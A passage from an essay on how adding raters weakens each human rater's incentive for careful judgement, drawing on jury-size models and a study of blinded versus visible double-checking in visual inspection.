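Extra raters also make each person's care less valuable. In the 50-cent example, careful reading adds $2 of value when a rater judges the pair alone. If four colleagues also judge it, each right 80% of the time, her vote decides the result only when they split two against two, which happens 15% of the time. Her careful reading then adds just 31 cents, less than the 40 cents of effort it takes. If the five raters shared the benefit equally, she would get 6 cents. With only two such colleagues, her careful reading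 would add 64 cents and still be worthwhile overall.

Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, applied this reasoning to court juries. Each juror on a larger jury has less reason to pay attention, so a larger jury may reach worse verdicts. But Spencer, Levine and Bag (2006) showed in *A note on: jury size and the free rider problem* that if jurors settle into different roles, accuracy can rise to a maximum and then stay there as the jury grows. *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2009) also found that committees larger than the ideal size cause only small losses, though the committee members in its model share their information before deciding.

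These models describe people who want the right verdict, so they fit volunteers and raters who get a share of the proceeds better than raters on flat pay.

Experiments on double-checking suggest that people put less effort into a second check when they can see the first checker's marks. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search images for rare targets, either alone or as one of two inspectors. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, people in pairs spent more time searching than those working alone. When the marks were visible, second inspectors searched for significantly less time than first inspectors, though the pairs still found more targets than individuals did. For preference judgements, hiding the first rater's choice from the second prevents copying and may also keep the second rater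 attentive.
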